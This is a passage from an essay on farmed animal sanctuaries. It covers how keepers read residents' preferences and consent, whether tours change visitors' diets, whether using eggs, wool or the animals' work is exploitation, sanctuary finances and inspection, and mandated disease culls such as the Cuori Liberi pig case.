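Animal scientists have studied what farmed animals want for decades, mostly by giving them a choice and recording what they do. In the 1970s Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens who had been living in cages tended to choose the cage at first but came to prefer the run after a little experience of it, so a scientist who relied on the first trial alone might have concluded that hens like battery cages.

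A simple choice shows which option an animal prefers, but not how strongly. To measure that, researchers make her work for what she wants, for example by pushing a gate that they make heavier until she gives up. In one Canadian experiment, dairy cows pushed about as hard to reach pasture as they did to reach fresh feed. A result like this would help a keeper choose between paying for more pasture and paying for a better barn.

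Effort isn't a perfect measure of desire, because some animals seem to like working. A pig who pushes open a stiff door may do so partly because she enjoys pushing it. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite a 1997 review by Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus of animals who prefer to work for food even when they could get it without working, possibly because they want to learn about their surroundings.

Preference tests rank only the options on offer, so a hen who chooses a large cage over a small one has not approved of cages. They also reveal what an animal wants now, and that may harm her later, as it would for a broiler chicken, who would always choose unlimited food.

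Blattner and colleagues add that most of this research serves the farming industry. It tests animals' preferences for bedding and food, which are matters of micro-agency, but never whether they want to live with us. This is a fair criticism of the questions, but the same method could address larger ones. When a cow at VINE stands at the gate between the two herds, she is taking something like a preference test about whom to live among, though nobody records the result.

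Such records would need careful reading, because a keeper might easily see a strong preference where there is none. If 20 cows with no preference each chose between two pastures on ten evenings, each cow would have about a 2% chance of picking the same side at least nine times, and the chance that at least one of them did so would be about one in three. Cows also follow their friends. If Rose always goes uphill, she may be going for the grass or following another cow, and the keeper would learn which only by watching what she does when her friend stays behind.

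### Consenting to touch and to research

Most of a keeper's daily interpretation is informal. In a guide to asking animals for consent, published by the Open Sanctuary Project, the educator Emily Tronetti advises waiting for the animal to approach and ask for touch, then pausing every few seconds. The person continues if the animal moves closer or puts herself under their hand, and otherwise gives her space. The pauses are the most useful part because an animal who tolerates stroking can look much like one who enjoys it until the stroking stops.

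Marie Leth's *Centering Animals* (2026) describes fieldwork at two Danish farmed animal sanctuaries in autumn 2021. She carried out six interviews and six observations, mostly while helping with repairs or attending open days, and tried to record how each situation might seem to the animals. She wanted to treat them as participants in the research, which raised the question of whether they had agreed to take part.

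The animals could not give informed consent because nobody can explain to them what an article is. Leth draws on earlier researchers for the minimum standard that an animal must be able to leave or stop taking part. She thinks researchers should also ask what the animals stand to gain, rather than only avoid harming them.

The right to leave protects an animal from being followed and stared at, but from little else. The animal cannot withdraw notes already taken or stop a keeper from telling its story. At one of the Danish sanctuaries, a caregiver told Leth about Willi, an elderly boar with a limp, and explained how breeding for small size had ruined his legs. Leth calls such people gatekeepers because they control access to the animals and supply much of what the researcher learns about them. If a gatekeeper misunderstands a resident, the researcher probably will too.

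Respecting an animal's refusal also affects the findings. At VINE, a group of geese honked at the researchers, who took this to mean "go away" and left, so they learned less about the geese than about animals who liked company. Researchers could reduce this problem by watching from further away, or by asking several keepers separately about the residents who avoid visitors.

Official ethics rules did not help with any of this. Leth's study had to pass an ethics review in Sweden, where she was employed, but the reviewers considered only how she would handle personal data about the human participants and did not consider the animals.

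### How wishes might bind a keeper

A keeper can understand what a resident wants and still not act on it. Donaldson and Kymlicka found that hardly any sanctuary mission statements mention a procedure for representing residents in decisions. They think good intentions cannot replace such a procedure, because carers in every kind of institution tend to confuse what is convenient for themselves with what is good for the people they look after.

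VINE makes important decisions in a big barn, with residents standing around. Pattrice jones says that this stops people from treating the animals as abstractions. It may well do so, because it is harder to vote to sell a pasture while looking at the cows who graze it. Someone may also notice a limp or a quarrel that bears on the decision. But the animals cannot follow the discussion, so they cannot object to a proposal or correct a false claim about themselves. People still decide what a cow's presence means. The animals most affected may also be absent, such as sheep whom the sanctuary may turn away.

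A contributor to GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals* accepts that such arrangements are a form of co-citizenship in a small local community, but questions how widely the example applies. Even within a sanctuary, "co-citizenship" is a generous description of the barn meeting, because co-citizens can normally outvote each other.

Another proposal is to appoint an advocate for the animals, who would ask whether a restriction is really necessary whenever someone justifies it on grounds of safety, practicality or urgency. Unlike the animals, an advocate can follow an argument and point out, for example, that a new fence mainly saves staff time. But she cannot check her own interpretation of what the animals want, and residents often want incompatible things. If the founder can dismiss her, she may also learn not to ask the hardest questions.

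Some organisations have tried something similar for nonhuman life in general. Participedia's *Zoöp (Zoöperation)* describes a model in which a formal contract gives a "Speaker" for nonhuman interests a place in an organisation's decisions. A contract is better than an informal role because management cannot quietly ignore it. Participedia also describes a mock citizens' assembly held in the Dutch city of Nijmegen in October 2023, in which people tried to represent cows while planning how cows and humans might live together in 2050. The assembly was an experiment, and its conclusions were not binding.

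*Representing Animals* (2024) opposes letting people represent animals in democratic votes, arguing that this may lead to more violations of the animals' rights. The danger is smaller at a sanctuary, where the keeper already makes every decision for the animals. An advocate who could only object, or delay an irreversible decision until someone gave a second opinion, would take no power away from the residents.

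Donaldson and Kymlicka also recommend bringing in outsiders, such as vets, experts on animal behaviour and other advocates. An outsider may question a habit that staff no longer notice, and can compare the sanctuary with others. The Open Sanctuary Project suggests a rule that staff must be able to explain clearly why they overrode a resident's choice, which would make outside review easier. If staff wrote their reasons down, a reviewer could read a year of them and see whether "safety" usually meant the animal's safety or somebody else's. The Project also warns that sanctuaries may unconsciously give some species a lower status, and written records would help show whether staff override hens more readily than cows.

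But reviewers don't know the individual animals, and they have prejudices of their own. Caregivers at the Danish sanctuaries told Leth that farm vets had doubted whether chronically ill residents could have a decent life and had paid too little attention to what the caregivers saw every day. Outside reviewers are probably better at checking procedures than at judging what a resident like Willi wants.

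Reversible trials depend least on anyone's opinion, because the animals' behaviour directly affects the result. The keeper opens a gate, moves a feeding time or houses two animals together, watches what happens, and can undo the change if it turns out badly. To make the trial binding, she should decide beforehand what would count as success, since otherwise she can always find a reason to prefer the old arrangement. She might write down that the hens will keep access to the orchard if at least half of them use it on most dry days in the second month.

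Trials cannot settle every question, because some decisions, such as castration and euthanasia, cannot be reversed. Even opening a gate can have permanent consequences if an animal has a serious accident. The keeper also chooses which trials to run. If she never considers letting the cows into the woods, she will not learn that they would like it, however carefully she watches them in the field.

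There is good evidence that sanctuaries change small things in response to what residents do, as VINE did with its health checks. No published case seems to show a barn meeting, an advocate or an outside reviewer leading a sanctuary to change a major policy. Donaldson and Kymlicka quote pattrice jones on making an important decision in the barn, but do not say whether the animals' presence altered it. The closest thing to a major change is probably VINE's exemption of birds who hide their nests from its ban on births. Blattner and colleagues do not say how the exemption came about, but a bird's own behaviour determines whether it applies to her.

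## What counts as using the residents

Sanctuaries promise not to use their residents, but people still benefit from them in many ways. Visitors pay to see the animals, and donors give money after reading the animals' stories. Hens lay eggs, sheep grow wool and every animal produces dung. Some pigs turn over soil, some dogs guard poultry, and most keepers enjoy the animals' company. Keepers disagree about which of these uses amount to exploitation.

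### Animals as ambassadors

Farm Sanctuary describes each of its residents as "an ambassador" whose story inspires kindness towards billions of other farm animals. Unlike a human ambassador, a hen hasn't accepted the post and doesn't know whom she represents, so the title is a euphemism for a job her keeper has given her. The job continues after visitors go home, because many sanctuaries invite them to "adopt" a particular animal and follow her life online.

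Tours also bring in money. Catskill Animal Sanctuary in New York State charges adults $25, according to its *Visit Us on A Public or Private Tour*. Nearby, Woodstock Farm Sanctuary's *Private Tours* advertises "one-on-one time" with residents for groups of up to five, who donate $250 or $500.

Sanctuary tours resemble zoo visits. Donaldson and Kymlicka worry that visitors may come away believing that people are entitled to confine animals and look at them, whatever the guide says about farming. They cite research suggesting that zoos mostly entertain visitors and teach them very little.

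The zoo comparison is a complaint about both what visitors learn and what residents go through. In *A Guide to Fostering Farmed Animal Agency in Sanctuary Education*, Tronetti connects the two with an imagined tour. Billie, a young cow, trots to the fence, pushes his head into a visitor's hands and nudges her when she stops scratching. Later, rain drives the group into a barn where an old cow called Daisy is lying in a corner. When the visitor touches her, Daisy's eyes widen and her skin flinches, but she stays where she is. Billie probably enjoys the tour, while Daisy is probably bothered by it. Tronetti also asks what people learn from hugging a cow who had no say in it, even if the hug makes them reconsider eating beef.

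Donaldson and Kymlicka report that most sanctuaries let visitors touch only animals who seek contact, although how easily an animal can avoid being looked at depends on the site. Woodstock Farm Sanctuary warns in *Public Education Tours* that it is "not a petting zoo" and that staff cannot guarantee contact with any particular resident. This is a good policy because it lets a shy goat stay behind the barn. Selling one-on-one time works against it, since a guide whose group has donated $500 has a reason to go and find the goat. Catskill has left all its birds off tours because of avian flu, so a sanctuary can evidently run tours without showing every resident.

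Telling a resident's story is easier to defend than showing her to strangers, because a hen doesn't know that her photograph is on a fundraising letter. But keepers may start making decisions for the sake of the story, such as putting a famous pig through one more operation because thousands of supporters are following his recovery.

### Visitors at VINE

VINE had no public visitor programme when researchers stayed there in April 2018. Blattner and colleagues wrote that its animals were "not on display" and that staff arranged buildings and routines around the residents as far as they could, rather than around fundraising or visitors.

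VINE was never closed to outsiders, though. In 2017 it started weekly drop-in sessions where children gave the animals treats and did an activity for the animals' benefit, according to *Pasture Pals* (2017). It now turns away casual visitors, because some of its residents survived petting zoos, but holds four public days a year. Visitors on these days do several hours of volunteer work before they get a tour and vegan snacks, according to VINE Sanctuary's *Want to visit?*. Activists, scholars and volunteer groups can arrange other visits.

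Farm Sanctuary's two sites, by comparison, had about 10,000 visitors a year when Faunalytics studied them. VINE's approach is easier on the residents, who meet fewer strangers and have a cleaner barn after each public day, but it reaches far fewer people. If tours persuade many visitors to stop eating animals, VINE is giving up a lot by not running more.

### Whether visits change diets

In 2015 Donaldson and Kymlicka found many anecdotes about visitors who had changed their lives, but no systematic research. Keepers still rely on anecdotes. Sentient Media quotes Lucie Cerny, president of RASTA Sanctuary, as saying that most of the tens of thousands of meat-eaters the sanctuary has hosted since 2001 have had "a change of heart", which she could hardly know without following up with them.

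Only one later study seems to have measured the effect of sanctuary tours. Farm Sanctuary commissioned it from Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, which published the results in 2020. Between July and September 2019, 1,230 visitors to the New York and California sites filled in a survey. The researchers randomly chose whether visitors answered before or after the tour, and 82% answered after. Both groups had chosen to visit, so comparing them shows how the tour itself affected people's views and plans.

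| Response | Before the tour | After the tour |
|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans planning to change their diet | 53% | 70% |
| Non-vegans likely to try making vegetarian or vegan meals | 66% | 76% |
| Planning to go vegan | 9% | 15% (difference not statistically significant) |
| Average agreement that diet is linked to animal suffering, out of 4 | 3.33 | 3.60 |

The tour seems to have led about one in six non-vegan visitors to plan a change of diet. It did not measurably change whether visitors thought farmed animals have personalities or feel pain, because nearly all of them believed this when they arrived.

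The evidence that people then ate differently is much weaker. Two to three months later, 215 of the 1,230 completed an online survey. A third of those who had been omnivores said they had moved towards veganism, for example by cutting down on meat. But the people who replied had already been eating fewer animal products and had been keener to change. The study also had no comparison group of people who had not taken a tour. More than half of non-vegans were planning a change before the tour, so some would presumably have made one anyway.

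The follow-up also depended on people's memories. Of those who replied, 46% said they had visited Farm Sanctuary in the past two months, but Faunalytics thinks many of them were misremembering the date of their original visit. Their reports of how much beef they had eaten since then may also be inaccurate.

Even if the changes were real, they may not have lasted. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite a 2014 poll by the Humane Research Council (now Faunalytics), which suggested that only about one in five Americans who become vegetarian or vegan stay that way. They think people need a supportive community to keep it up, which a sanctuary hours from home can't easily provide.

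It is also unclear how much the animals contributed to the effect. Cerny credits visitors' bonds with residents, and people Faunalytics interviewed after tours remembered meeting the animals best. But when Faunalytics asked visitors who still ate meat which part of the tour had most interested them in giving it up, 53% chose learning about cruelty to farm animals and 23% chose observing and learning about the animals. A lecture could teach people about the cruelty without disturbing the residents, but fewer people would drive to the countryside to hear one.

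In *Animal sanctuaries aren’t best use of resources*, written for Slaughter-Free America, a sceptical activist says he grew up on an "educational" farm where many people were fond of the animals but kept eating meat. He suspects that sanctuary visitors are already inclined to change, and says that a fair test would need truly random visitors. That would be the right test of whether sanctuaries could convert the general public. To learn how tours affect the people who actually come, researchers could give half of those who want a tour a place now and the rest a place in six months, and compare the two groups' grocery receipts during the wait.

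Visits to working farms can change people's minds in either direction. Ventura, von Keyserlingk and colleagues (2016), in *What Difference Does a Visit Make?*, surveyed 50 people before and after they toured a 500-cow dairy farm. After the tour, about a quarter thought better of the cows' lives and a third thought worse of them. Some were reassured by the gentle handling, while others disliked the lack of pasture and the early separation of calves from their mothers. A sanctuary has the gentle handling and the pasture, so a visitor could conceivably leave with a better opinion of farms. The Faunalytics results suggest that this is not the usual effect at Farm Sanctuary, where guides talk about factory farming and show a video of it. We can learn little from those results about sanctuaries that just let people pet the sheep. Faunalytics also did not report whether visitors became more comfortable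 with keeping animals behind fences, which Donaldson and Kymlicka also worried about.

Faunalytics' *Research Round-Up* advises sanctuaries to cite the study when showing funders their value. Sanctuaries can fairly say that a well-run tour changes what people intend to eat, but nobody has yet shown that it changes what they eat a year later.

### Who may eat the eggs

Staff at Peaceful Prairie Sanctuary in the United States feed the hens' eggs back to them, and the sanctuary's *Their Eggs, Not Ours* (2012) calls the hens the eggs' "rightful owners". The hens follow whoever is collecting the eggs from barn to barn, and will force their way through a shut gate to reach the eggs.

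The hens plainly want the eggs, but it is less clear that eggs are good for them. A laying hen may benefit from the protein and from the calcium in the shell. The Open Sanctuary Project warns that nobody knows the long-term effects, that heavy breeds don't need the extra fat, and that eggs from medicated hens may contain traces of the drug. Farm Sanctuary used to feed eggs to its hens but has stopped, according to its *Sanctuary Questions*. It now composts them or gives them to people who feed them to wildlife or other rescued animals. Some keepers won't give eggs away because they feel the eggs are not theirs to give.

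Other sanctuaries let staff, volunteers or visitors eat the eggs. Farm Sanctuary accepts that these eggs are not products of exploitation, but will not give them to people because it doesn't want to make eating eggs seem normal. Karen Davis of United Poultry Concerns took a similar view when asked about a sanctuary considering sending eggs to its donors, with the hens as "ambassadors". In *Is It Okay for Sanctuaries to Give Hens’ Eggs to Donors?*, Davis (2014) replied that the chickens, not their eggs, should be the ambassadors, and that the gift would encourage people to see hens as suppliers. She did not object to feeding the eggs to other residents.

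The strictest view is that people should never eat eggs. Microsanctuary Resource Center's *Why There Are No Humane Ways to Consume Eggs* holds that there is no ethical way to do so, however well the hen is loved. *World Egg Day and the Silent Suffering of Hens* adds that a hen cannot consent, and that it is always wrong to take the product of someone's labour without consent for a benefit you don't need.

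The argument from consent is weaker than it looks, because a hen cannot consent to a keeper composting her egg or feeding it to a pig either. She also seems to have no interest in what happens to an egg she has abandoned. If she wants to eat it and it won't harm her, that is a good reason to let her have it first, but it doesn't show that a volunteer who eats a leftover egg has wronged her.

A better argument against eating or selling the eggs is that it gives keepers a conflict of interest. An implant may spare a hen a good deal of illness, but it also stops her laying, so a keeper who wants the eggs has a reason to put it off. Such a keeper also has a reason to admit young hens from laying breeds ahead of old hens or roosters.

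Giving eggs to visitors might also encourage them to keep hens of their own, and the sanctuary could later find itself turning away their unwanted roosters. The Open Sanctuary Project's *Why You Shouldn’t Advocate for Backyard Eggs* reports that the request most sanctuaries receive most often is to take a rooster from someone who keeps chickens for eggs.

### Selling the wool

Shearing leaves a sanctuary with fleeces even if it doesn't want them. Visitors to Farm Sanctuary often ask what is wrong with buying wool if sheep need shearing anyway. Mishler (2026) replies on the organisation's behalf in *Sanctuary Questions* that commercial farms often castrate lambs without pain relief, and that many ranchers cut skin from the lambs' hindquarters to prevent maggots. Some starve sheep for a day before shearing so that the animals struggle less. Farms send sheep to slaughter when their wool declines,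 sometimes at only five years old.

These are good reasons not to buy wool from a farm, but none of them applies to a fleece from a sanctuary, so Farm Sanctuary needs another argument for not selling its own. Its *Why Do Sheep Need Shearing?* argues that if a sheep's life is her own, the wool "isn't really ours to use or sell", and that selling it would treat her as a commodity again. Staff instead spread the wool on hillsides, where it rots or birds take it for their nests. In 2010, however, Farm Sanctuary donated some to help soak up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. This was a sensible use of the wool, but it suggests that the organisation objects to selling wool rather than to using it.

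Two Canadian sanctuaries insulate their residents' barns with the wool, and one also uses it as bedding, according to *Shearing*, an article on what vegan sanctuaries do with their fleeces. Others sell wool to raise money for their residents. Tronetti's guide treats selling socks made from a resident's wool as a possible indirect harm, because it may suggest to buyers that using sheep for wool is fine. It might, but a customer who would otherwise have bought ordinary wool socks also gives farms slightly less business. Nobody seems to have studied which effect is larger.

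Selling wool would bring in little money. Farm Sanctuary's New York site had more than 80 sheep when it described its shearing. If each gave three kilos of wool a year and raw wool sold for $3 a kilo, the flock's wool would bring in about $720 a year. To make much more, a sanctuary would have to sell souvenirs, such as a scarf with a photograph of the sheep who grew the wool, and those are also the products most likely to make wool look charming. For most sanctuaries, the income probably isn't worth the argument over selling wool.

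Manure is much less controversial than eggs or wool, although it also comes from the animals' bodies and is worth money. Sanctuary One composts its residents' manure and teaches classes in how to do it. A few sanctuaries ban anything that looks like a contribution from the animals, but others sell manure with little objection. This is probably because nobody breeds or kills cows for their manure, so selling it doesn't promote an industry. This suggests that people object to using eggs and wool mainly because of what using them implies about farming.

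### When work is exploitation

According to Donaldson and Kymlicka, most sanctuaries are wary of anything that looks like animal work, often because they believe that expecting animals to work for people is exploitative in itself. The best reason for this belief is that a resident depends on her keeper for food and cannot leave, so nobody can be sure that she cooperates freely. On this view, the work is exploitative even if she enjoys it.

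Donaldson and Kymlicka disagree. They count work as exploitation if people coerce or manipulate an animal into doing it, if it is unsuitable or dangerous, if it crowds out the rest of her life, or if people ignore or belittle her contribution. Otherwise, they think that work can be good for her, as it often is for people, and that preventing her from contributing can be disrespectful. Their examples include a dog who likes to guard, an ox who carries hay to other animals, and residents whose company comforts people.

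On the stricter view, all useful work is exploitation. A sanctuary that won't let an ox carry hay for that reason should also stop its tours, because meeting visitors is useful work too, as is appearing in a fundraising appeal. Few sanctuaries would accept this. Under Donaldson and Kymlicka's tests, a sanctuary could keep Billie at the fence but would have to leave Daisy alone.

Pigs make a good test case because many of them love to root. Suppose a keeper lets four pigs into a weedy plot for three weeks each autumn and plants beans there in spring. On the stricter view, she is exploiting them, because they depend on her and she has saved herself the digging. On the same view, she would have done no wrong if she had planted nothing. Yet the pigs would have spent those three weeks in the same way, so it is hard to see how planting the beans harms them.

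A defender of the stricter view could reply that the beans will change how the keeper behaves. By the next autumn she needs the plot dug on time, so she may feed the pigs less to make them dig harder, shut them in after they have lost interest, or start preferring strong young pigs to lame old ones. She also decides for herself whether she has gone too far. The worry is serious, and a flat ban would be easier to enforce. But a keeper who gets nothing from the arrangement has less reason to open the plot to the pigs at all, so having an outsider check on her seems better than a ban.

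Donaldson and Kymlicka's tests would require her to leave the gate to the pigs' usual field open and feed them normally there, so that they dig the plot only if they want to. She could scatter a few treats in the soil if the pigs are well fed, but doing so when they are hungry would force them to work. She would need to clear the plot of wire, glass and poisonous plants before letting them in. The pigs would also still need time to sleep, wallow and see their friends, which the open gate largely ensures.

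Acknowledgement is the oddest of the tests, since a pig doesn't care whether anyone thanks her, but it could still affect how people treat her. A keeper who remembers that the pigs dug the garden may be less inclined to see them as a burden, and can give them some of the beans grown there. The keeper must also go on looking after any pig who never digs.

The pigs are most likely to lose out in spring, when the keeper has to fence them out of the plot to protect her seedlings. They may lose their favourite place to dig without understanding why. If she wants their help again in autumn, she should have another patch of ground ready for them.

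## When money runs out or the authorities step in

A sanctuary that treats its animals well also has to keep operating for as long as they live. A calf may live for another twenty years, so a founder who takes her in at fifty is promising to feed her until seventy, or to find somebody else who will. If a sanctuary had only a 3% chance of failing in any one year, the calf would have a 54% chance of being able to spend all twenty years there. A hen with eight years left to live would have a 78% chance of being able to stay for the rest of her life.

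### What a resident costs

Feed is the easiest cost to estimate. These figures are rough, assume typical American retail prices and leave out bedding, vets, fencing and wages.

| Resident | Diet | Feed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass for half the year, then about 120 small bales of hay at $8 each | $960 |
| Large pig | 2.5 kilos of pellets a day at 80 cents a kilo | $730 |
| Hen | 115 grams of pellets a day at 80 cents a kilo | $34 |

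A hen costs little to keep until she needs veterinary care. Even at $90 each, two implants a year to stop her laying cost more than five times as much as her food.

Labour usually costs more than feed. On these assumptions, a sanctuary with 20 cows, 30 pigs and 100 hens would spend about $44,500 a year on feed. Two full-time staff on $40,000 each would cost nearly twice that. Even then, two people would struggle to check 150 animals seven days a week. Many founders therefore do much of the work unpaid. Karla Dumas feeds the nearly 100 animals at Yesahcan in Florida before starting her full-time job at Humane World for Animals. This saves a lot of money, but the residents depend on one person's health and probably on her salary too.

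Sanctuaries get most of their income from donations, including monthly sponsorship of particular animals, grants and legacies. Tours help, but at the $25 that Catskill Animal Sanctuary charges adults, the sanctuary in the example would need 1,780 visitors a year just to pay for feed. Donors tend to respond to dramatic rescues, but an animal's most expensive years often come much later, when she is old and donors already know her story. A keeper short of money may be tempted to rescue another animal because the appeal will bring in donations, even though the sanctuary will then have to feed that animal for life.

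### When a keeper cannot go on

If a sanctuary closes, its residents need new homes, but other sanctuaries are already turning animals away. The keeper can ask those sanctuaries to make an exception, look for private adopters or find somebody to take over the site. If these efforts fail, the animals may be put down or sold. When an American charity dissolves, it must pass its assets on to another charitable purpose. Because the animals are legally property, its board could in principle sell them and donate the proceeds. A keeper who wants to rule this out has to act in advance, for example by arranging for another sanctuary to take the animals and setting aside money for their care.

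Odd Man Inn's takeover of the Pig Preserve in Tennessee shows the advantage of keeping a sanctuary open. The pigs kept their land and companions, and nobody had to find 160 places elsewhere. But if the new keepers are right about the years of neglect, help came late. An exhausted keeper may be slow to admit that she can't cope, particularly if she knows that nobody else has room.

Finding places for even a much smaller group of animals can take months. After Hurricane Florence flooded pig farms in North Carolina in 2018, Erika Lovato put up a temporary shelter behind her rented house for more than 43 escaped pigs. Eccles and Chang report that she moved most of them to other sanctuaries over the following months, then bought land and started her own sanctuary.

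A much larger rescue took place in 2016 at a neglected farm divided among tenants in Westport, Massachusetts. The farm was not a failed sanctuary, but the case shows how long care can last after a rescue. *Six ‘Farm of Horrors’ Survivors Still Standing at Tiverton Sanctuary* (Carini, 2026) reports that about 1,400 animals had been living on its 70 acres, some in manure so deep that their hooves had rotted. About 300 died and rescuers got 1,100 out. Ten years later, at least six were still alive and in the care of a sanctuary in neighbouring Rhode Island.

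### Who inspects a sanctuary

Police discovered the conditions at Westport after a 911 call. They found that two starving dogs had escaped from one tenant's plot and eaten several goats on another. Problems at sanctuaries also often come to light only if a neighbour or visitor notices them, because in most places nobody routinely inspects their animal care. Charity regulators may look at a sanctuary's accounts, but these don't show whether the animals are healthy.

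The main outside check is voluntary accreditation by the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries. A sanctuary applies and submits its policies and records, then assessors visit and compare its housing, feeding, veterinary care, staffing, safety, finances and governance with written standards. They also ask what will happen to the animals if the sanctuary has to close. The Federation can refuse or withdraw accreditation, but only the authorities can take a neglected animal away.

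About 36 accredited organisations keep farm animals, compared with perhaps several hundred farmed animal sanctuaries worldwide. The figure of 36 slightly overstates how many of these sanctuaries are accredited, because some of the organisations mainly keep other species. At Black Beauty Ranch in Texas, for example, only about 120 of more than 600 animals came from farms. Lack of accreditation is weak evidence of poor care, since small sanctuaries may lack the money or time to meet the standards. But without accreditation, donors have little to go on except the sanctuary's own account and what they can see on a tour.

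Accreditation also leaves out much of what matters to a resident. Assessors can check that a sanctuary has a euthanasia policy, but they are not there when a keeper decides to delay euthanasia for another week. When they measure a pen, they cannot easily tell whether the pig in it has spent two years trying to get into the next field. No outside body regularly reviews how often keepers override residents' wishes, or whether they had good reasons.

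### The pigs of Cuori Liberi

The authorities can also harm residents that are well cared for. Progetto Cuori Liberi ("Free Hearts Project") is a sanctuary in Lombardy, where farmers raise more than half of Italy's pigs. In early September 2023 it announced that two of its pigs had died of African swine fever, a highly contagious viral disease that kills most of the pigs it infects but does not affect humans. The local health authority ordered that all the sanctuary's surviving pigs be killed.

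The activist Steph Rivetti gives the sanctuary's account of what followed. Lawyers appealed to the regional administrative court, which set a hearing for 5 October but did not suspend the order. On 15 September activists formed a human barrier, and the officials left. On 20 September officers in riot gear arrived in dozens of police vehicles, confronted about forty activists and dragged the property's owners out of their home. Public vets then killed nine pigs, although one of the groups that later sued counts ten. Plant Based News reports that the vets killed them out of sight of the sanctuary's staff.

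The outcome of the case depended on two European Union regulations. Lottini (2025), in *La tutela della salute animale tra interessi confliggenti e approccio ‘one health’*, explains that the main animal health regulation lists several ways to control a serious outbreak, including quarantine, vaccination and killing. The sanctuary's supporters argued that officials should have chosen a less drastic measure from this list. But a second, more detailed regulation requires officials to kill all animals of the affected species at the site of the outbreak, and allows them discretion only in the restricted zone around it. EU law treats any place that keeps pigs as an "establishment", so this requirement applied to the sanctuary just as it would to a farm.

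There were two possible exceptions. Officials can postpone the killing if they give the animals an emergency vaccine, but no vaccine was available. They can also spare animals of high "cultural or educational" value. In December 2024 the regional court doubted that rescued pigs qualified merely because their keepers had a worthy purpose. It added that the exception requires a clear separation between healthy and sick animals, and these pigs had lived together. The animal groups also sought damages, arguing that the killing was itself the harm, but the court rejected the claim, partly because they had not identified any material loss.

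Two years earlier, in October 2022, a court in Rome had been more sympathetic to another sanctuary, Sfattoria degli Ultimi, where the health authority wanted to kill the animals. Wanted in Rome's *Calls for pigs in Rome sanctuary to be spared from swine fever* reports that there were 140 pigs and wild boar, none of them infected. The court held that the order was unlawful because officials should first have considered whether the animals had cultural or educational value. It thought that a sanctuary could reasonably claim to teach respect for animals. The rulings can be reconciled because the Roman animals were healthy and merely lived inside a restricted zone. A sanctuary may therefore have a decent legal argument against a cull, but almost none once the virus arrives.

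In November 2026 Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, rejected the final appeal in the Cuori Liberi case, according to Zazoom's *Maiali uccisi nel rifugio* (2026), which relays the newspaper Il Giorno. The Italian network of sanctuaries responded that the authorities could now do the same again and be formally in the right. That seems correct, since an order by the Commissario straordinario alla PSA (2026), the official in charge of fighting swine fever in Italy, still places the disease in the EU's most serious category. A ministerial decree gave animal shelters their own definition in March 2023, but Lottini notes that farm rules still apply to them because no specific law covers them. A bill introduced in 2022 would recognise them separately.

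### Whether the killing was justified

The best reason to kill the pigs was to protect others nearby. Swine fever has no cure, and the virus can travel on boots and tyres as well as in live animals. FNOVI, the Italian federation of vets' professional bodies, defends the officials on these grounds and quotes the court's view that immediate killing would have been proportionate even if the law had allowed a choice. Officials did not single out the sanctuary. When one sow tested positive on a Lombardy farm in 2024, they killed all 6,200 pigs there within a week, according to ABC News' *Swine fever sweeps Italy's north, threatening production of prized prosciutto and livelihoods*.

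Animal groups reply that sanctuary pigs are different. LAV's *Sentenza TAR Cuori Liberi* (2024), a statement by one of the Italian groups that brought the case, argues that they have left the food chain and should count as companion animals. Reclassifying the pigs as pets wouldn't make them less infectious, but nobody trucks them to a fattening unit or a slaughterhouse, so they have fewer ways to spread the virus. This is a good argument for letting officials consider quarantine. It is weaker when dozens of supporters are camped around an active outbreak, because even careful people might carry the virus away.

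The court said that killing the pigs promptly would have spared them a painful death from the disease. This is true of pigs who were already dying, but it does not justify killing a pig who might never have fallen ill. LAV also says that when the sanctuary asked for vets to put down some suffering pigs, the vets came the next day, after the pigs had died. If so, officials were quicker to enforce the order than to relieve the suffering the court thought the order would prevent.

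The two sides also disagree about what the neighbouring pigs stood to gain. Officials want to save farmed pigs from disease so that farmers can slaughter them later. Someone who thinks pig farming is wrong will give little weight to the industry's losses, but should still care that an outbreak kills thousands of pigs, through fever or emergency gassing. If nine pigs could have been isolated at little risk, it would have been worth trying. It is doubtful that anyone could have isolated them safely, because they had been living in a mixed group with the virus.

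The ruling suggests that a sanctuary might protect its pigs by dividing them into small groups with separate yards, tools and boots, and by asking officials to recognise their educational value before any outbreak. If one group fell ill, the keeper could at least argue for sparing the others. But the pigs would lose friends and space every day to guard against an outbreak that may never happen.

### Bird flu

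Sanctuary birds face much the same rules. In March 2022 five turkeys died suddenly of bird flu at Pumpkin Wall Farm Sanctuary in New Hampshire. Its founder, Brendena Fleming, asked the state vet to test the other 75 birds individually. The vet refused, and state workers killed them all. Fleming had also asked for the birds to be killed humanely away from the sanctuary, but officials said moving them could spread the virus. American vets call this kind of killing "depopulation" rather than euthanasia because speed can take priority over the gentlest method.

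One negative test would have proved little, since an infected bird can test negative at first. Repeated tests on isolated birds would have been more informative, and are much more feasible for 75 birds than for the 1.4 million hens whom officials had killed at one site in Pennsylvania that spring. Eccles and Chang blame international trade for the refusal to make such distinctions, because countries want to regain disease-free status and resume exports quickly. This explains a lot about policy on farms, but the danger to nearby farms better explains the policy on sanctuaries. The World Organisation for Animal Health tells countries not to ban poultry imports over infections in birds who are not kept as poultry, which seems to include most sanctuary residents.

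Birds who never catch the virus may still lose their freedom. Here With Us Farm Sanctuary was 27 miles from the Pennsylvania outbreak, inside a control zone where keepers could neither take in new birds nor let their own mix with wild ones. It built enclosures with canopy roofs, which probably protected the birds but also kept them away from the other residents. Eccles and Chang warn that such emergency measures could become permanent as the virus becomes a constant presence.

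In November 2025 the British government ordered everyone in England with 50 or more birds to keep them housed. Smaller flocks outside outbreak zones were exempt, but only if their keepers did not sell or give away eggs. A sanctuary with 49 hens outside those zones could therefore let them out if it fed the eggs back to them, but not if it gave the eggs to volunteers.

In Canada, birds can be killed under bird flu policy even after they recover. When tests confirmed the virus at Universal Ostrich Farms in British Columbia in December 2024, the food inspection agency ordered the whole flock killed. The virus killed 69 birds, but the owners argued that the survivors were healthy and valuable to science. They lost in court, and in November 2025, ten months after the last deaths from the outbreak, the agency had more than 300 ostriches shot. This was a commercial farm, but a sanctuary would face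 the same policy if it tried to save recovered birds.

Eccles and Chang think sanctuaries should respond by working harder to end animal farming, since crowded farms help dangerous viruses spread. They mention Rowdy Girl Sanctuary, which helps ranchers move into other work, such as growing crops. With no poultry industry to protect, officials would have much less reason to kill a sanctuary's hens. But wild birds now carry the virus too, so keepers would still need to protect their flocks.

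### Fire and flood

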